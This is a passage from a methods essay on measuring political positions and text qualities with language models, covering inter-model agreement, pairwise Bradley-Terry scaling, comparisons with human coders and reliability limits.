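An arbitrary rule could also have brought the models closer together, although Gara claims it would have moved the scores without doing so. If the definition had been based on the parties' age, the models would have agreed almost perfectly. Gara accepts that the test cannot show whether the models moved towards the truth or towards a standard set by the definition.

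Some disagreements came from ambiguity in the question. The widest split concerned whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that overthrew the Syrian government and then replaced it, supports or opposes "the regime". Five models scored it −9 or −10 and four scored it between +7 and +8. Their explanations gave the same facts, but some models took the regime to be the old government and others the new one. The median of the nine scores is −9, but if one of the five had used the other reading, the median would have been about +7. The models split similarly on Tunisia's Ennahda because it opposes the current president but defends the constitutional order that came before.

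Three language models then classified the causes of the 22 widest disagreements about regimes. They attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. These percentages are rough because the models agreed with one another only 76% of the time.

In a pilot, Claude scored parties again, this time from supplied documents. The 117 new scores correlated with its earlier ones at only 0.65 and differed from them by 3.7 points on average. Each model differed from the rest of the panel by an average of 1.9 to 2.3 points, so supplying documents changed Claude's scores more than switching to another model would have. The pilot used one model and a small sample, and a party's own documents may be biased in its favour, so the new scores are not necessarily better. But they show that close agreement among models answering from memory is poor evidence of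 what they would conclude from the documents.

Gara also checked whether American and Chinese models disagreed more with each other than with models from their own country. The extra disagreement was at most 0.29 points on any subject. This is evidence against a large national bias, but not against a bias that all nine models share. Gara plans to collect independent human scores to test for a shared bias.

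### What carries over to pairwise judgements

Because Gara's models gave direct scores, alpha partly measures whether they used the numbers in the same way. Pairwise questions avoid this problem, so agreement on them may be much higher or lower. Licht and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rate how much fear of immigration survey answers expressed, and found an alpha of only 0.08 between the two models' ratings. But after the researchers weighted the ratings by their probabilities, the models' orderings correlated with a human scale at 0.63 and 0.68.

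Ambiguous questions are a problem for both direct scoring and pairwise comparison, but they are harder to notice in pairwise answers. Direct scores of −9 and +8 for the same senator show that two models read the question differently. But if the models disagree about which of two senators is more liberal, they may have interpreted "liberal" differently, or the senators may be close. A researcher can ask the models to explain their answers on pairs where they disagree, especially when the two senators are far apart on the scale.

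The other two experiments also use pairs. A researcher can ask about the same few hundred pairs with and without a definition of "liberal", then with a summary of each senator's record. If adding the records changes many more answers than repeating the questions does, the original scale reflects what the model remembered about the senators, which may differ from their records.

### Comparing models with people

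Licht and colleagues built their reference scales by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to crowdworkers' pairwise comparisons. Although probability-weighted ratings ordered the texts at least as well, pairwise comparison was often better for the distances between them. The table gives the rank correlation with the human scale, followed by the typical error in a text's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two methods used Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples. The third used DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, which the researchers trained on 2,000 human comparisons:

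| Texts | Pairwise | Weighted ratings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.89 (0.19) |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.89 (0.19) |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.56 (0.19) | 0.66 (0.29) | 0.73 (0.22) |

For grandstanding, weighted ratings ordered the texts better than pairwise comparison did, but their errors in position were about 50% larger. A researcher who plans to use the scores in a regression may therefore prefer pairwise comparison even if its rank correlation is lower. The small trained model ordered these texts best, and 500 human comparisons were enough for it to match the best prompted model. Researchers can thus use human comparisons to train a better model as well as to benchmark existing ones.

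Bussing, Howard and Lerner (2024), in *Can We Measure Legislative Complexity with LLMs?*, compared GPT-4 with human coders, who were the researchers and their students. Both had the same instructions and judged which section was easier to understand in the same 625 pairs of sections from American laws. Every pair included one of five reference sections, which ranged from very simple to very complex. The researchers then fitted the same Bradley-Terry model to both sets of answers, with features of the text as predictors.

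Most features had similar effects on people's and GPT-4's choices. For example, each reference to existing law reduced the log-odds of calling a section easier by 0.200 for people and 0.183 for GPT-4. The exception was whether a section gave power to a government agency. This had no clear effect on people's choices (0.132, standard error 0.115), but GPT-4 tended to find such sections easier (0.591, standard error 0.120). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who used GPT-4's scale to study why Congress delegates power could therefore reach a conclusion that the human scale does not support, even though the two scales agree well overall. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether the model's disagreements with people are related to the variables they plan to study.

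Bussing and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 22,425 random pairs without the reference sections, and the relationships vanished or reversed. They conclude that a scale needs well-chosen reference texts. But the regression compares the features of the two texts in each pair, so it should not need common reference texts to detect an effect. The new sections varied much more in length, which may have influenced GPT-4's choices. There was also no human scale for these pairs to check the results against.

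Good agreement in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, three models' rankings of policy proposals correlated with people's rankings at 0.52 to 0.82 in France, but at 0.13 to 0.67 in Brazil.

### When people disagree with one another

Human judgements also contain errors, which limits how often even a perfect model can agree with them. Suppose two people choose different items in 30% of pairs. The equal-error formula used earlier for swapped pairs then implies that each person disagrees with the majority view on about 18% of pairs. A model that always gave the majority view would appear wrong equally often when compared with one person. If some pairs are harder than others, the best possible agreement is even lower.

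A scale that combines many judgements can be much more reliable than the individual judgements. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, asked crowdworkers to compare 100 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. For each of 934 pairs, three people said which argument was more left-wing and three said which was more right-wing, with the option of calling the two equal. All three gave the same answer on only 28% of pairs for the left-wing question and 22% for the right-wing question. Yet the rankings from the two questions agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.89.

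The researchers also derived rankings from the direct scores of 22 models. These rankings' agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, so human inconsistency does not explain the whole gap. Robinson and colleagues argue that people are better at comparing arguments than at judging them one at a time. Their evidence is that alpha was only 0.31 when people said whether a single argument was political. That comparison is unfair because the questions were different and the 0.31 is for individual answers, while each ranking combined about 2,800 answers.

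Even a perfect scale can be expected to correlate with a benchmark no more highly than the square root of the benchmark's reliability. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, calculated this limit for reviews of papers at a machine learning conference. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.327, and the average of about four reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.663, so a perfect scale would correlate with the averages at about 0.81.

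In a sample of 232 papers with a wider range of scores, the limit rose to 0.95. GPT-4o-mini's pairwise ranking of these papers correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.41. Dividing this correlation by the limit raises it only to 0.43, so unreliable reviewers were not the main reason it was low. The limit is also based on the assumption that human errors are random, so it does not account for a bias that people and the model share, such as the effect of fame.

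Researchers can estimate the limit only if they know how much people disagree. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with 13,952 human comparisons, but only one person judged each pair, so researchers can't calculate how often two people would agree. They could get a rough substitute by fitting a separate scale to each half of the human answers and comparing the two.

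### When no human benchmark exists

If researchers have several models but no human answers, they can estimate which models to trust from the judgements themselves. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, gave each model $k$ its own number, $\sigma_k$, in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}.$$

All the models share one set of scores, and a model with a large $\sigma_k$ has less influence on them because its answers depend less on the differences between items. On a collection of summaries, the models with the smallest $\sigma_k$ also tended to agree best with people. But the rank correlation between the combined ranking and human scores rose only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505.

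The method gives more influence to consistent models, so a model that always named the more famous senator could have a lot of influence. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without correct answers to check against, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples, such as the small validation sample described earlier, to estimate how accurate the models are and which errors they share. For a scale of senators, two experts could independently compare 100 pairs after reading the senators' records. Some of the pairs should be ones on which all the models agree, because a shared error produces no disagreement. If the experts agreed with each other on 100 pairs of this kind and contradicted the models on five, the estimated error rate for such pairs would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2%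 to 11%.

Experts on parties that no longer exist may be hard to find, and contacting experts in a war zone may be unsafe. In these cases, Gara proposes relying on documents and tying each score to a passage that other people can read.
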